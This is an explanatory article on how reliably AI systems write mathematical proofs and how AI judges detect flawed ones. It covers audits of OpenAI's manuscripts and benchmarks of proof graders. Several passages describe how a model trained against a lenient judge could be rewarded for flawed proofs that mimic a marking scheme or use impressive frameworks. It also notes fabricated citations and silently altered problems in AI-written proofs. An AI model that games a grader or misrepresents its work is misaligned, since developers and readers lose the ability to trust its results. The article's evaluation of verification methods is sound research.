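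First Proof says that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. For ProofCouncil, this comparison appears to count the problem it lost to a technical fault in June, since it passed only six. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed, and notes that "correct" still allows minor, easily repaired errors. Even so, nine out of ten on unpublished research problems is far more than the two that held up in the organisers' own trials in February.

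Correctness improved more than the writing did. Reviewers scored exposition separately, and about a third of ProofCouncil's responses received a negative average score. Only one of its ten answers was wrong, so at least two of the badly written proofs must have been correct. Citations were adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil's better results cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

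The Erdős problems episode shows why experts check citations as well as inferences. In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Checking the proofs line by line would not have exposed the mistake, which was the claim that they were new.

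### The audit of ten OpenAI proofs

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, using arguments that an internal model had produced. People then prepared the manuscripts with a model's help, and the model formalised the results in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reports on individual chapters and found that no confirmed substantive error in any main result had survived scrutiny.

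In the audit, an error counts as confirmed only if someone has established a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a counterexample. A step without enough justification is an unresolved gap, and if a report did not go deep enough to judge a step, that step's verification is incomplete. The two reports on chapter 8 agree that nobody has confirmed an error, but one recommends minor revisions, while the other asks for major revisions because several analytic passages are too compressed to check. The audit therefore treats the chapter as neither refuted nor fully verified.

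In chapter 6, the reviewer made the mistake. The proof uses a condition on the average probability of failure, and the manuscript marks failure with a bar over the symbol for success. Software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewer read a condition on the probability of success and objected to it. The objection was plausible for the altered formula and could even have led to a counterexample, but it did not apply to the original. An AI judge that works from extracted text could reject a valid proof for the same reason.

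Later research independently supports some of the conclusions. Chapter 7 gives a proof that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can approximately solve a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points) to within a factor of n^(1/400). Song has since claimed the same for the much larger factor n^(1/8−ε). If Song's theorem is right and uses the same definitions, OpenAI's weaker conclusion must also be true, even if the proof in chapter 7 contains an error.

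Zhou has independently found a pair of groups that refutes a conjecture by Alain Connes. OpenAI's result in chapter 4 refutes the same conjecture, but it also asserts that an infinite family of such groups exists, which Zhou's work does not reproduce. Other mathematicians have used the construction in chapter 3 to obtain new examples. That is better evidence for the argument itself, since they had to work through it to use the construction.

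The audit has its own limits. Three of the chapters have only one report each, and the number of reports does not show how many people reviewed the work independently. Some reviewers used AI, and the archive does not always record how much. The reviews were favourable, but they were partial checks that varied in thoroughness, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not claim to have reconstructed the ten proofs.

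### The release of 722 manuscripts

Two months later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, far more than reviewers could check at that pace. The manuscripts covered 372 families of related results. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a formalisation in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean formalisation could contain errors.

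OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day of their release because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. The wrong sign in the proof about the circle, by contrast, did not invalidate the result. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs and correcting statements to fixing a single outdated citation.

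Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit. Infobae, relaying Scientific American, says that outside experts detected the error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says that researchers identified errors in the papers and that OpenAI identified the sign error. OpenAI may have confirmed an error that someone else had pointed out, but the reports do not settle this. Either way, the error came to light only after publication.

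Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is 0.4 per cent, but this does not measure the model's error rate, because the number of withdrawals also depends on how many manuscripts have been read carefully. Experts would expect to find about three fatally flawed manuscripts if 1 per cent were flawed and they had properly checked 40 per cent of them, or if 10 per cent were flawed and they had checked 4 per cent. Nobody has published how many manuscripts had been read closely by 7 October.

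Counting withdrawals also counts one error three times, because two other withdrawn results relied on the flawed argument. Adding the 14 revisions would not make the error count more accurate, since some repaired proofs but at least one only updated a reference. By contrast, referees read every submission in the second batch of First Proof, so 22 out of 39 is the failure rate for those systems on those problems.

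The outside experts who commented expected more errors to appear. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought that most of the results would be correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the results that had not been verified in Lean, which were more than half of the total. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Readers would still have had to check whether the Lean statements matched the papers, but they could have concentrated on that.

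Close reading was progressing slowly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and considered seven relevant. Only one had been verified in Lean. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Deleting such emails is the traditional defence against bad proofs, but the First Proof reports suggest that it would now discard some valid ones. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed better citations in the papers he looked at.

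OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A developer who wants to know how often a training reward would be applied to an invalid proof needs the rate of invalid proofs across all attempts, including those OpenAI discarded. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

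## How well AI judges detect incorrect proofs

Experts can read only a small share of the proofs a training run produces, so the reward usually depends on an AI judge. Researchers need proofs whose validity they already know to find out how often the judge is wrong.

### Natural and planted errors

One way to get incorrect proofs for testing a judge is to collect proofs that models have written and have experts mark them. The errors are then the kind a judge will meet in training. But if the experts overlook a flaw, a judge that finds it is marked wrong. The proofs also differ in many ways at once. If a judge accepts a long flawed proof and rejects a short one, we can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the length, the subject or the kind of flaw influenced it.

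The other way is to take a correct proof and plant an error in it, such as changing "divisible by 8" to "divisible by 16". The researchers know where the error is, and they can compare two texts identical except for one line. But planted errors may be unlike the ones models make, and how hard they are to detect also depends on who plants them. Ospanov and colleagues compared two sets of flawed solutions to problems from the same competition, one with errors planted by a language model and the other with errors planted by people. The judges' marks were closer to the reference marks on the set with the model's errors.

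### VerifierBench

Kong and colleagues collected 888 expert-checked proofs into a test called VerifierBench, which uses natural errors. To select the proofs, they had a model called Intern-S2-Preview-35B judge each candidate several times. They dropped the proofs that were easy for it to judge and kept plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. The numbers of mistakes they report imply that a little under half of the 888 proofs are invalid.

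This selection makes the test harder than ordinary use, but it may also remove the best-hidden flaws. If Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted an invalid proof every time, the verdicts would all agree, and the proof would be excluded just as an easy one would be. The test may therefore exaggerate how often judges fail on a typical proof, while containing few of the flaws that a model could exploit most reliably in training.

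These are the results for six of the 11 judges:

| Judge | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate | Rejection score, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7 |

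Claude Opus 4.8 accepts nearly every valid proof, but it also accepts 62 per cent of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts only 27 per cent of the invalid proofs but rejects a fifth of the valid ones. If half of all proofs are valid, 39 per cent of the proofs that Claude Opus 4.8 accepts are invalid, compared with 25 per cent for GPT-5.5-xhigh. Claude Opus 4.8's rejections are more reliable, however. Under the same assumption, 91 per cent of the proofs it rejects are invalid, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5-xhigh.

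The two models may differ more in strictness than in ability, so a low rejection rate alone does not prove that a model cannot find errors. Suppose a judge scores every proof and accepts those above a cut-off, and that the scores of valid and invalid proofs form two bell curves of equal width. The reported rates then put the centres of the curves 1.4 standard deviations apart for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, so the two models separate valid from invalid proofs about equally well. With a higher cut-off, Claude Opus 4.8 would accept 79 per cent of valid proofs and reject about 75 per cent of invalid ones, almost exactly the rates of GPT-5.5-xhigh. The bell curves are an assumption, and Kong and colleagues gave every judge the same instructions, so they did not test whether stricter wording would have this effect.

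The figures date from July 2026. Newer models may be better judges, including GPT-6 Astra, which did well in First Proof's third batch. But skill at writing proofs is an imperfect guide to skill at judging them. Kong and colleagues compared the two skills on 31 problems from doctoral qualifying examinations. Across 11 models, those that wrote better proofs tended to reject more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78), but they also tended to reject more valid ones. Proof-writing skill had a correlation of only 0.21 with the combined judging score.

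### Rejecting a proof for the right reason

A judge can reject an invalid proof without having found what is wrong with it. For example, it might reject the proof that all horses have the same colour for leaving "colour" undefined. The verdict is right, but a model trained with it as a reward learns to add a definition, and the judge may then accept a proof that still fails at the step from one horse to two.

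The last column of the table takes into account the judge's reasons, which a second model, gpt-oss-120b, compares with the experts' notes. If the experts found a fatal error, the judge gets the full point for rejecting the proof when it reports that error and every relevant recoverable one, without raising any serious false objection. It gets 0.75 if it finds the first fatal error but misses some smaller ones or raises a few unfounded objections, and 0.5 if its reasons match the experts' notes poorly or not at all. It gets nothing for accepting an invalid proof. In a human check, gpt-oss-120b's assessments agreed with the experts' 96.7 per cent of the time.

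On this scale GPT-5.5-xhigh drops from 73.3 to 55.1. Even a rejection on entirely wrong grounds earns half a point, so 55.1 is not the percentage of invalid proofs in which the model found the right error. Its rejections earned an average of 0.75 points (55.1 divided by 73.3). Every rejection could have earned 0.75, or about half could have earned 1 and the rest 0.5. The share of rejections with poor reasons is therefore between zero and one half.

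The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.8 gives 0.92 points per rejection, so at most about 15 per cent of its rejections had poor reasons. This is approximate because its acceptance rate also differs slightly between the two ways of scoring, falling from 96.4 to 93.8 per cent. It rejects few proofs, but when it does, it has usually found the same error as the experts. This is consistent with a capable judge that has a lenient cut-off.

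### Errors that judges miss

Kong and colleagues found reasoning errors in 74 of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted: 51 unjustified leaps, 15 calculation mistakes, five false claims and three circular arguments. Among the other 38, 14 were incomplete (for example, missing a case), 11 were based on a misreading of the problem and 11 referred to the wrong earlier step.

In 65 of the 112 proofs, the flaw was a leap or an incomplete argument, where the text lacks something necessary, as in the earlier example of a missing case.

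Kong and colleagues conclude that judges struggle when they have to examine an argument as a whole. The more detailed count only partly supports this, because a miscalculation occurs in one place and a leap in reasoning often occurs between two consecutive lines. A judge could have caught many of these errors by checking why each line follows, as the mathematicians in the eye-tracking study seem to have done.

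The three missed circular arguments are hard to interpret because Kong and colleagues don't report how many the collection contains. Missing three of 60 would be a good result, and an encouraging one since Demski kept finding this flaw in model-written proofs, but missing three of four would be poor. Leaps may likewise top the list because models make them so often, rather than because they are hard to detect.

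Some of the missed errors are also minor. A proof that cites step 4 instead of step 3 counts as invalid here, even if every statement in it is true.

GPT-5.5-xhigh also rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of those errors to excessive strictness. In one type of case, the judge rejects a sound stability argument because it uses a standard approximation without repeating the routine derivation. The judges' instructions, which were to note any plausible but under-justified step and to "judge conservatively", may have encouraged this. Weber's mathematicians faced the same difficulty with the gap in the student's argument about multiples of 3.

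Avoiding an error and detecting it are also different skills. Reasoning and structural errors accounted for 28 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failures when it wrote proofs, but for 99 of the 112 invalid proofs by other authors that it accepted.

### Planted errors and marking schemes

Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in 48 solutions from the USA Mathematical Olympiad to make the human-written part of their test, Trojan-Bench. In their study, 20 models mark solutions from 0 to 7 in two settings. In the blind setting, a judge gets only the problem and the solution. In the full setting, it also gets a correct reference solution and a marking scheme that lists the points for each part of the proof.

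The measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 if all marks coincide and 0 if they agree no better than chance. It counts a gap of two points four times as heavily as a gap of one. The two human annotators reached 0.76. No judge reached 0.70 even in the full setting, and the best blind result was 0.53.

On average, the extra material improved agreement slightly, by 0.06, but three models that Ospanov and colleagues class as small did worse with it. The average distance between the model's mark and the human mark rose from 2.44 to 3.07 points for Qwen3-8B, from 1.88 to 2.23 for Kimi-K2.5 and from 1.77 to 1.92 for GPT-5 Mini.

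One problem is about sharing a circle of cupcakes among several people. The correct proof links each person to stretches of neighbouring cupcakes that the person values at 1 or more in total. One flawed solution links people to single cupcakes instead, so someone who values ten cupcakes at 0.1 each is linked to none. It then applies Hall's theorem, a result about matching people to things they are linked to, but uses the wrong links. The human mark for this solution was 0.

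GPT-5 Mini gave this solution an average of 0.75 points in the blind setting and labelled the definition a fatal flaw. With the marking scheme, its average rose to 5.62. It still gave no points for the definition, but it gave partial credit for Hall's theorem and a later step, even though it flagged that both relied on the mistaken definition. On another solution to the same problem that also deserved 0, Kimi-K2.5's average rose from 0.69 in the blind setting to 7 with the marking scheme, with full marks in all 16 attempts.

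Ospanov and colleagues suggest several reasons why a marking scheme might make a judge more lenient. A blind judge has to give one number for the whole proof, so an error in the definition lowers the value of everything that depends on it. A judge with a marking scheme can score each item separately and award the points for Hall's theorem because the solution uses it. The scheme also describes a correct proof, so a flawed proof with the same outline matches it well. Finally, the judge may start from three points on a three-point item and deduct a little.

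The change in marks is direct evidence of the effect of the instructions and extra material, because nothing else changed when the same model marked the same solution. The reasons for the change are an interpretation of six cases, which Ospanov and colleagues chose because they had the largest difference between the two settings. In these cases the judges never received the marking scheme without the reference solution, so either could have caused the leniency. Ospanov and colleagues write that larger models carry an early error through to the later items, but one of their examples is an exception. When Gemini-3-Pro-Think marked a cupcake solution that contained the same kind of mistake, it deducted points for the definition but gave full credit for two later items. Its average mark over 16 attempts was 5.25, and the human mark was again 0.

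The marking scheme has the opposite effect on proofs that models wrote from scratch. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts mark 435 such proofs of olympiad and university competition problems from 0 to 7. All six judges they tried were too generous without help, by between 0.9 points (o3) and 2.6 points (GPT-4o). With a marking scheme, every one of them became stricter, including the weakest. Ospanov and colleagues tested two Qwen models on both kinds of flawed proof, which allows a closer comparison. The figures give the average difference from the reference mark, so a plus sign means that the judge was too generous:

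| Judge | Planted errors, blind | Planted errors, with scheme | Model-written proofs, blind | Model-written proofs, with scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.63 | +3.23 | +1.98 | +1.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −3.40 | +1.54 | +1.04 | +0.41 |

The likely explanation is how the planted errors were made. Each of those solutions started as an official one, so it still follows the outline in the marking scheme. A model that fails at a problem by itself often takes a different route or never reaches the key steps, and the scheme helps the judge see what is missing. If this is right, a marking scheme helps a judge catch ordinary failures but makes a weak judge more likely to accept a flawed proof that follows the outline of a correct one. Training against such a judge would reward a model for producing that kind of proof.

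### Polished frameworks and unearned credit

Ma and colleagues used their results to build a judge called ProofGrader. It runs o3 five times on each proof, with the reference solution and the marking scheme, and combines the marks. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. The conditions were favourable because the judge used the experts' marking scheme, and o3 did worse with a newly generated one.

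They then read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs differed from the expert mark by at least two points. When ProofGrader gave too many points, it had typically rewarded a solution for following the structure of the marking scheme or for using a sophisticated framework, such as a specially invented transformation, even though the central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps in justification, such as a claimed reduction to a simpler problem whose solution would not solve the original.

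These cases suggest that an impressive framework can earn undeserved points, but they do not prove it. Solutions to hard problems may be more likely to have both an elaborate framework and a false central claim, and the judge may have missed the error because the claim was hard to check. We would also need to know how often ProofGrader gave the right grade to solutions that built an elaborate framework around a false claim.

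ProofGrader over-marked at a rate of 10.8 per cent and under-marked at 12.2 per cent, so it was not generous overall. A judge that simply rewarded polish would not be too harsh this often. In the under-marked cases, ProofGrader had penalised an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, deducted points twice for one flaw or required too much detail.

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the o3 judge's errors were less balanced, and it gave the weakest proofs, those with a mark of 0 to 2, an average of 1.7 points too many. Ma and colleagues suggest that a judge without this material can't determine how much progress a proof has made. That would explain the excess even if style had no effect, because a judge that can't identify the hard step may give credit for the meticulous routine parts that First Proof's referees noticed.

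A judge might also prefer proofs in its own style. Ma and colleagues had three models mark each other's proofs and their own, with these average differences from the expert mark:

| Judge | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Gemini-2.5-Pro | Proofs by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each over-mark their own proofs most, but o3 marks its own proofs more harshly than the other models' proofs. All three are more generous to Gemini-2.5-Pro's proofs than to o3's. This could be because of the style of Gemini's proofs, or because they contain a kind of mistake that all three judges miss.

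### Comments and length in formal proofs

*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test whether explanations and length mislead judges. It contains 250 pairs of proofs, one correct and one incorrect, of competition problems stated in Lean. In 50 of the pairs, the incorrect answer is Python code rather than a Lean proof. Lean confirms which proof is correct, so the labels do not depend on an expert spotting the error. Judges are useful even though Lean can check the proofs, because Lean only passes or fails a proof and gives no credit for partial progress.

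The judge has to pick the correct proof without Lean's help. It sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and scores only if it is right both times. Tossing a coin each time would score 25 per cent. These are the results for three general-purpose models and three models trained as judges:

| Judge | One small edit | Misleading comments | Long proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 52% | 60% |
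| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 32% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 40% | 36% |
| Selene-1-70B | 44% | 44% | 20% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 28% | 34% | 2% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 16% | 40% | 0% |

In the pairs with comments, the incorrect proof contains plain-English comments defending the flawed reasoning. Five of the six judges did at least as well on these as on proofs with one small edit. The general-purpose models did no worse on long proofs, while the trained judges did far worse. Each figure is based on only 50 pairs, so a result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the differences for Claude Opus 4.5 may be due to chance.

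The groups differ in origin as well as in comments and length. The proofs with small edits were originally correct proofs by a specialised theorem-proving model. The proofs with comments are failed attempts by such models and may have contained more obvious errors from the start. The comments could therefore have misled the judges even if these proofs were still easier to reject than ones with a single wrong symbol. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the long proofs, working directly from the theorem.

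Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote 50 incorrect proofs that contain typical mistakes but were not meant to be long, which helps to separate the effect of length from that of authorship. Selene-1-70B scored 18 per cent on these, CompassJudger-14B 12 per cent and RISE-Judge-7B 8 per cent, so something other than length causes most of their trouble with the long proofs. Length may explain why CompassJudger-14B and RISE-Judge-7B scored even lower on the long ones, at 2 per cent and zero, but with 50 pairs those drops amount to five and four proofs.

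Ulusan and colleagues have direct evidence that the order in which two proofs are presented, which is irrelevant to their validity, can change a judge's verdict. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0 per cent of the time when it came first and 69.7 per cent when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model trained to write Lean proofs, the figures were 94.9 and 9.8 per cent, so it chose the first proof almost regardless of content. GPT-4o favoured the second proof, with figures of 45.7 and 53.4 per cent. The proofs in each pair were the same both times, so the order must have caused the difference.

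This result concerns the order in which the judge sees the proofs, which is not a surface feature of either one, so it doesn't show that polish has a similar effect. The effect of order is also much easier to correct for. A developer who rewards the better of two proofs can ask for a verdict in both orders and discard the verdict if it changes. Correcting for polish in the same way would require rewriting both proofs in the same style without altering any step.

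## Checking procedures that go beyond reading once

Most of these tests score a judge on a single reading of each proof. The same model may catch more errors if it reads the proof repeatedly or in small pieces, or if it is given a different task. All these procedures need more computation than one reading, and some make the judge reject more valid proofs.

### Repeated checking with a veto

In the simplest procedure, the judge reads the proof several times, and the proof passes only if every reading accepts it. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts 78.9 per cent of valid proofs and 26.7 per cent of invalid ones on one reading. If eight readings were independent, like eight tosses of a coin, the chances of passing all of them would be:

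- 0.789⁸ ≈ 0.15, or 15 per cent, for a valid proof
- 0.267⁸ ≈ 0.00003, or 0.003 per cent, for an invalid proof

In the earlier example with 50 valid proofs among 1,000 attempts, one reading accepted 39 of the valid proofs and 254 invalid ones. If a proof had to pass all eight of eight independent readings, seven or eight valid proofs would be accepted and almost certainly no invalid ones. The developer could trust every acceptance, but 85 per cent of the valid proofs would receive no reward.

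A model that rereads the same proof tends to overlook the same things each time, so its readings are not independent. The imaginary judge accepts visible flaws 5 per cent of the time and hidden flaws 85 per cent of the time. Eight readings catch practically every visible flaw, but 0.85⁸, or 27 per cent, of the hidden ones still pass. If hidden flaws also make up 27 per cent of all flaws, about 7 per cent of invalid proofs get through, instead of the 0.003 per cent that would if the readings were independent.

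Kong and colleagues measured the effect on a judge that they had trained themselves, using 94 proofs that they had kept out of its training:

| Procedure | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight readings with a veto, if independent | 19% | 99.999% |
| Eight readings with a veto, as measured | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The veto rejected far fewer valid proofs than it would have if the eight readings were independent, but it also caught far fewer invalid ones. The share of invalid proofs accepted fell from 23 to 15 per cent. Those 15 per cent passed all eight readings, so about two thirds of the invalid proofs that the judge accepts on a typical reading are ones it accepts every time. A ninth reading would probably change little. The sample is also small. If half of the 94 proofs are invalid, the veto rejected about four more invalid proofs and one more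 valid proof than a single reading did.

Training the judge made a bigger difference than rereading. Before this training, the model rejected 51.6 per cent of the invalid proofs. An early version trained only on whether its verdict was right rejected 67.3 per cent, and one also trained on its reasons rejected 72.1 per cent.

### Why a majority vote does not help

A developer with several readings of a proof could also accept the majority verdict. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared this rule with the veto on 300 graded solutions to olympiad problems. Adding readings steadily improved the results with the veto but hardly changed them with a majority vote.

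Suppose a judge has a 30 per cent chance of finding a flaw each time it reads a proof, independently of its other readings. Over nine readings, it finds the flaw at least once 96 per cent of the time, but finds it in five or more readings only 10 per cent of the time. A majority vote is therefore less likely to catch this flaw than a single reading, and helps only with flaws that the judge finds more than half the time.

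The veto has the opposite weakness, because one mistaken objection sinks a valid proof. How much this matters depends on the judge. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the objections that had led judges to reject solutions with full marks from the human graders, and sorted them by whether they were justified:

| Judge | Serious error | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
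| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger judges, 27 of the 50 supposedly wrong rejections pointed to a serious error or a gap that would be hard to fill. The human graders had missed these, so the measured acceptance rates make the judges look worse than they are. For the small Qwen model, nearly all the objections were unfounded, and each further reading adds another chance of an unfounded objection. Huang and colleagues were assessing their own method, and a reader who has just seen an objection may be more likely to agree with it. Someone with no stake in the method who didn't know which objections came from it would give a more reliable count.

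### Looking at one part at a time

A judge that reads a whole proof eight times puts as much effort into the easy parts as the hard ones. Huang and colleagues therefore also tried checking in rounds. The judge first checks the whole proof, then looks closely for errors in each half, and then in each quarter, stopping as soon as it finds one. An obvious mistake may take only one check to find, while three rounds take up to seven (1 + 2 + 4).

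On 1,000 olympiad solutions, this procedure raised GPT-5-mini's rejection rate from about 66 per cent to 82 per cent and lowered its acceptance rate from 92 to 85 per cent. (The 66 per cent is implied by the acceptance rate and harmonic mean that Huang and colleagues report.) It also gave better results than asking the model to reason for longer in a single reading with the same amount of computation.

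However, cutting a proof at the halfway point ignores the structure of the argument, so it may separate a claim from the assumption it needs. The judge then has to look for that assumption elsewhere in the proof.

### Pseudo-formalisation

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a method in which a language model rewrites a proof as a series of blocks that follow its logical structure. Each block has its own premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary language. It also names the earlier results it uses, and these references may not form a loop. This rules out one kind of circular argument, in which a block depends on its own conclusion through other blocks.

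The procedure has four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof in blocks, with instructions not to repair or strengthen anything. It can then compare the result with the original and correct any differences.
2. The model checks each block separately. It sees the block's premises, its proof and the statements of the results it uses, which it takes as true.
3. The model goes through all the objections and decides which count, depending on how strict the user wants it to be.
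4. The procedure repeats these steps several times and applies a veto.

One solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem includes an early result that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. In a later lemma, this result is applied as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. Several paragraphs may separate the two statements in the original text, and a reader who remembers "something about signs" can easily miss the change. In the rewritten proof, the early result appears next to the lemma that misuses it, and the model detected the mismatch.

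Language models tend to perform worse as their input gets longer. If a proof is divided into short blocks that are not nested too deeply, the amount of text the model has to consider at once doesn't grow with the length of the proof. This is a theorem about proofs already in that format, and it doesn't guarantee that a model can rewrite a given proof that way.

#### The test on First Proof submissions

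The most relevant test used 16 of the AI-written proofs from First Proof's second batch, 13 flawed and three correct. They come from three of the four systems and include only proofs on which the referees agreed. GPT-5.5 condensed the referees' reports into a list of 24 separate errors. Recall is the share of these errors that a procedure finds, and precision is the share of its objections that match a listed error. An objection matches only if it identifies both where the error is and why it is an error.

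| Procedure, one run | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the original proof | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Pseudo-formalisation | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The judge found about 13 of the 24 errors when it read the original proofs and about 16 with pseudo-formalisation, and it raised four or five unfounded objections in each case. Repeated runs raised recall to 0.71 with pseudo-formalisation but left it almost unchanged for ordinary reading. The judge apparently missed the same errors every time it read the original text, as in Kong and colleagues' experiment, and rewriting the proofs exposed some of them.

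A difference of three errors is small, and GPT-5.5 also decided which objections matched the list. Three correct proofs are too few to measure an acceptance rate. The ordinary readings were also more thorough than usual, because in both procedures the model looked up cited definitions, searched for counterexamples, and checked that the proof used each cited result correctly and addressed the problem as stated. These checks target the fabricated citations and unacknowledged changes to the problem that the First Proof organisers had found in the first batch.

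#### Which part of the procedure helps

A larger test used 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, with every step labelled. After eight runs, ordinary reading and pseudo-formalisation had each found around 90 per cent of the incorrect steps, but pseudo-formalisation wrongly flagged 28 per cent fewer steps per solution. When used to judge whole proofs, pseudo-formalisation caught more of the flawed ones but was not consistently more precise.

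Removing one part of the procedure at a time shows which parts help. If the model rewrites the proof and then reads the new version in one go, it still does better than with the original. If it skips the rewriting and judges each step of the original separately, with the whole solution in view, it needs six runs, or about 56 calls, to find as many errors as one ordinary reading. It does even worse if it judges each step with only the problem statement in view. Stating the premises explicitly seems to help as much as splitting up the work. Without step 3, the procedure does worse than ordinary reading, so many of the objections to individual blocks must be unfounded or too minor to matter.

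The third test used 100 research papers whose authors later disclosed a total of 109 errors. Even after eight runs, both procedures missed roughly 40 per cent of these errors. Pseudo-formalisation did better at every number of runs, and its advantage remained when stronger or weaker versions of the same model did the checking.

One run also takes much more computation than one reading. A competition solution yields about ten blocks, each with its own check, and the rewriting and final decision add more. Part of the gain could come from this extra computation. But repeated ordinary reading barely helped in the First Proof test, which suggests that computation isn't the whole explanation. The rewriting can also introduce mistakes or repair the error that the judge was supposed to find. Developers could avoid both problems by training models to write their proofs in blocks from the start.

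### Arguing for every mark

Some judges make the same mistake on almost every reading. Gemini-3-Pro marked the 48 USA Mathematical Olympiad solutions with planted errors 16 times each. All 16 marks agreed for 38 of the solutions, but the average mark was 1.4 points too high. Ospanov and colleagues conclude that no amount of voting can correct such a bias. However, their settings exaggerated the agreement by making the models nearly always choose the most probable wording. Huang and colleagues allowed more variation and gained more from repeated readings.

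Ospanov and colleagues propose MABGrader, which produces variety by changing the question. For each mark from 0 to 7, the model assumes that the mark is right and writes the best defence it can. The same model then rates each defence for fairness from 1 to 5, and the procedure chooses the mark with the best-rated defence. Like debate, this compares competing arguments, but one model writes all of them and can compare them with the reference solution and the marking scheme.

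Ratings vary, so one rating per defence isn't enough, but rating all eight many times would be expensive. MABGrader treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. It rates each defence once and then always chooses the one with the highest value of

m + 0.25 × √(2 ln t / n),

where m is the defence's average rating so far (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), n is the number of ratings it has had and t is the number of the current round. The second term favours defences with few ratings. In round nine, a defence with one rating of 4 out of 5 has a value of 0.75 + 0.52 = 1.27, and one with a rating of 2 has 0.25 + 0.52 = 0.77. The next rating goes to the stronger defence, and the weak ones rarely get a second look.

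The cupcake solution that Gemini-3-Pro had marked far too generously shows why this can work. When the model had to justify a mark of 0, its argument was that a correct theorem earns nothing in a setting where it makes no sense. Its argument for a 6 relied on the student having implicitly corrected the mistake, which the text didn't support. MABGrader gave the solution 0, as the human graders had.

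The figures for all 48 solutions give the agreement with the human marks as quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0.76 for the two human annotators:

| Judge | One reading | Majority of 16 readings | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The three weaker judges improved considerably, but the best one gained nothing over a majority vote. Gemini's marks went from 1.4 points too high on average to 0.3 too high, and Qwen's went from almost 2 points too high to 1 point too low.

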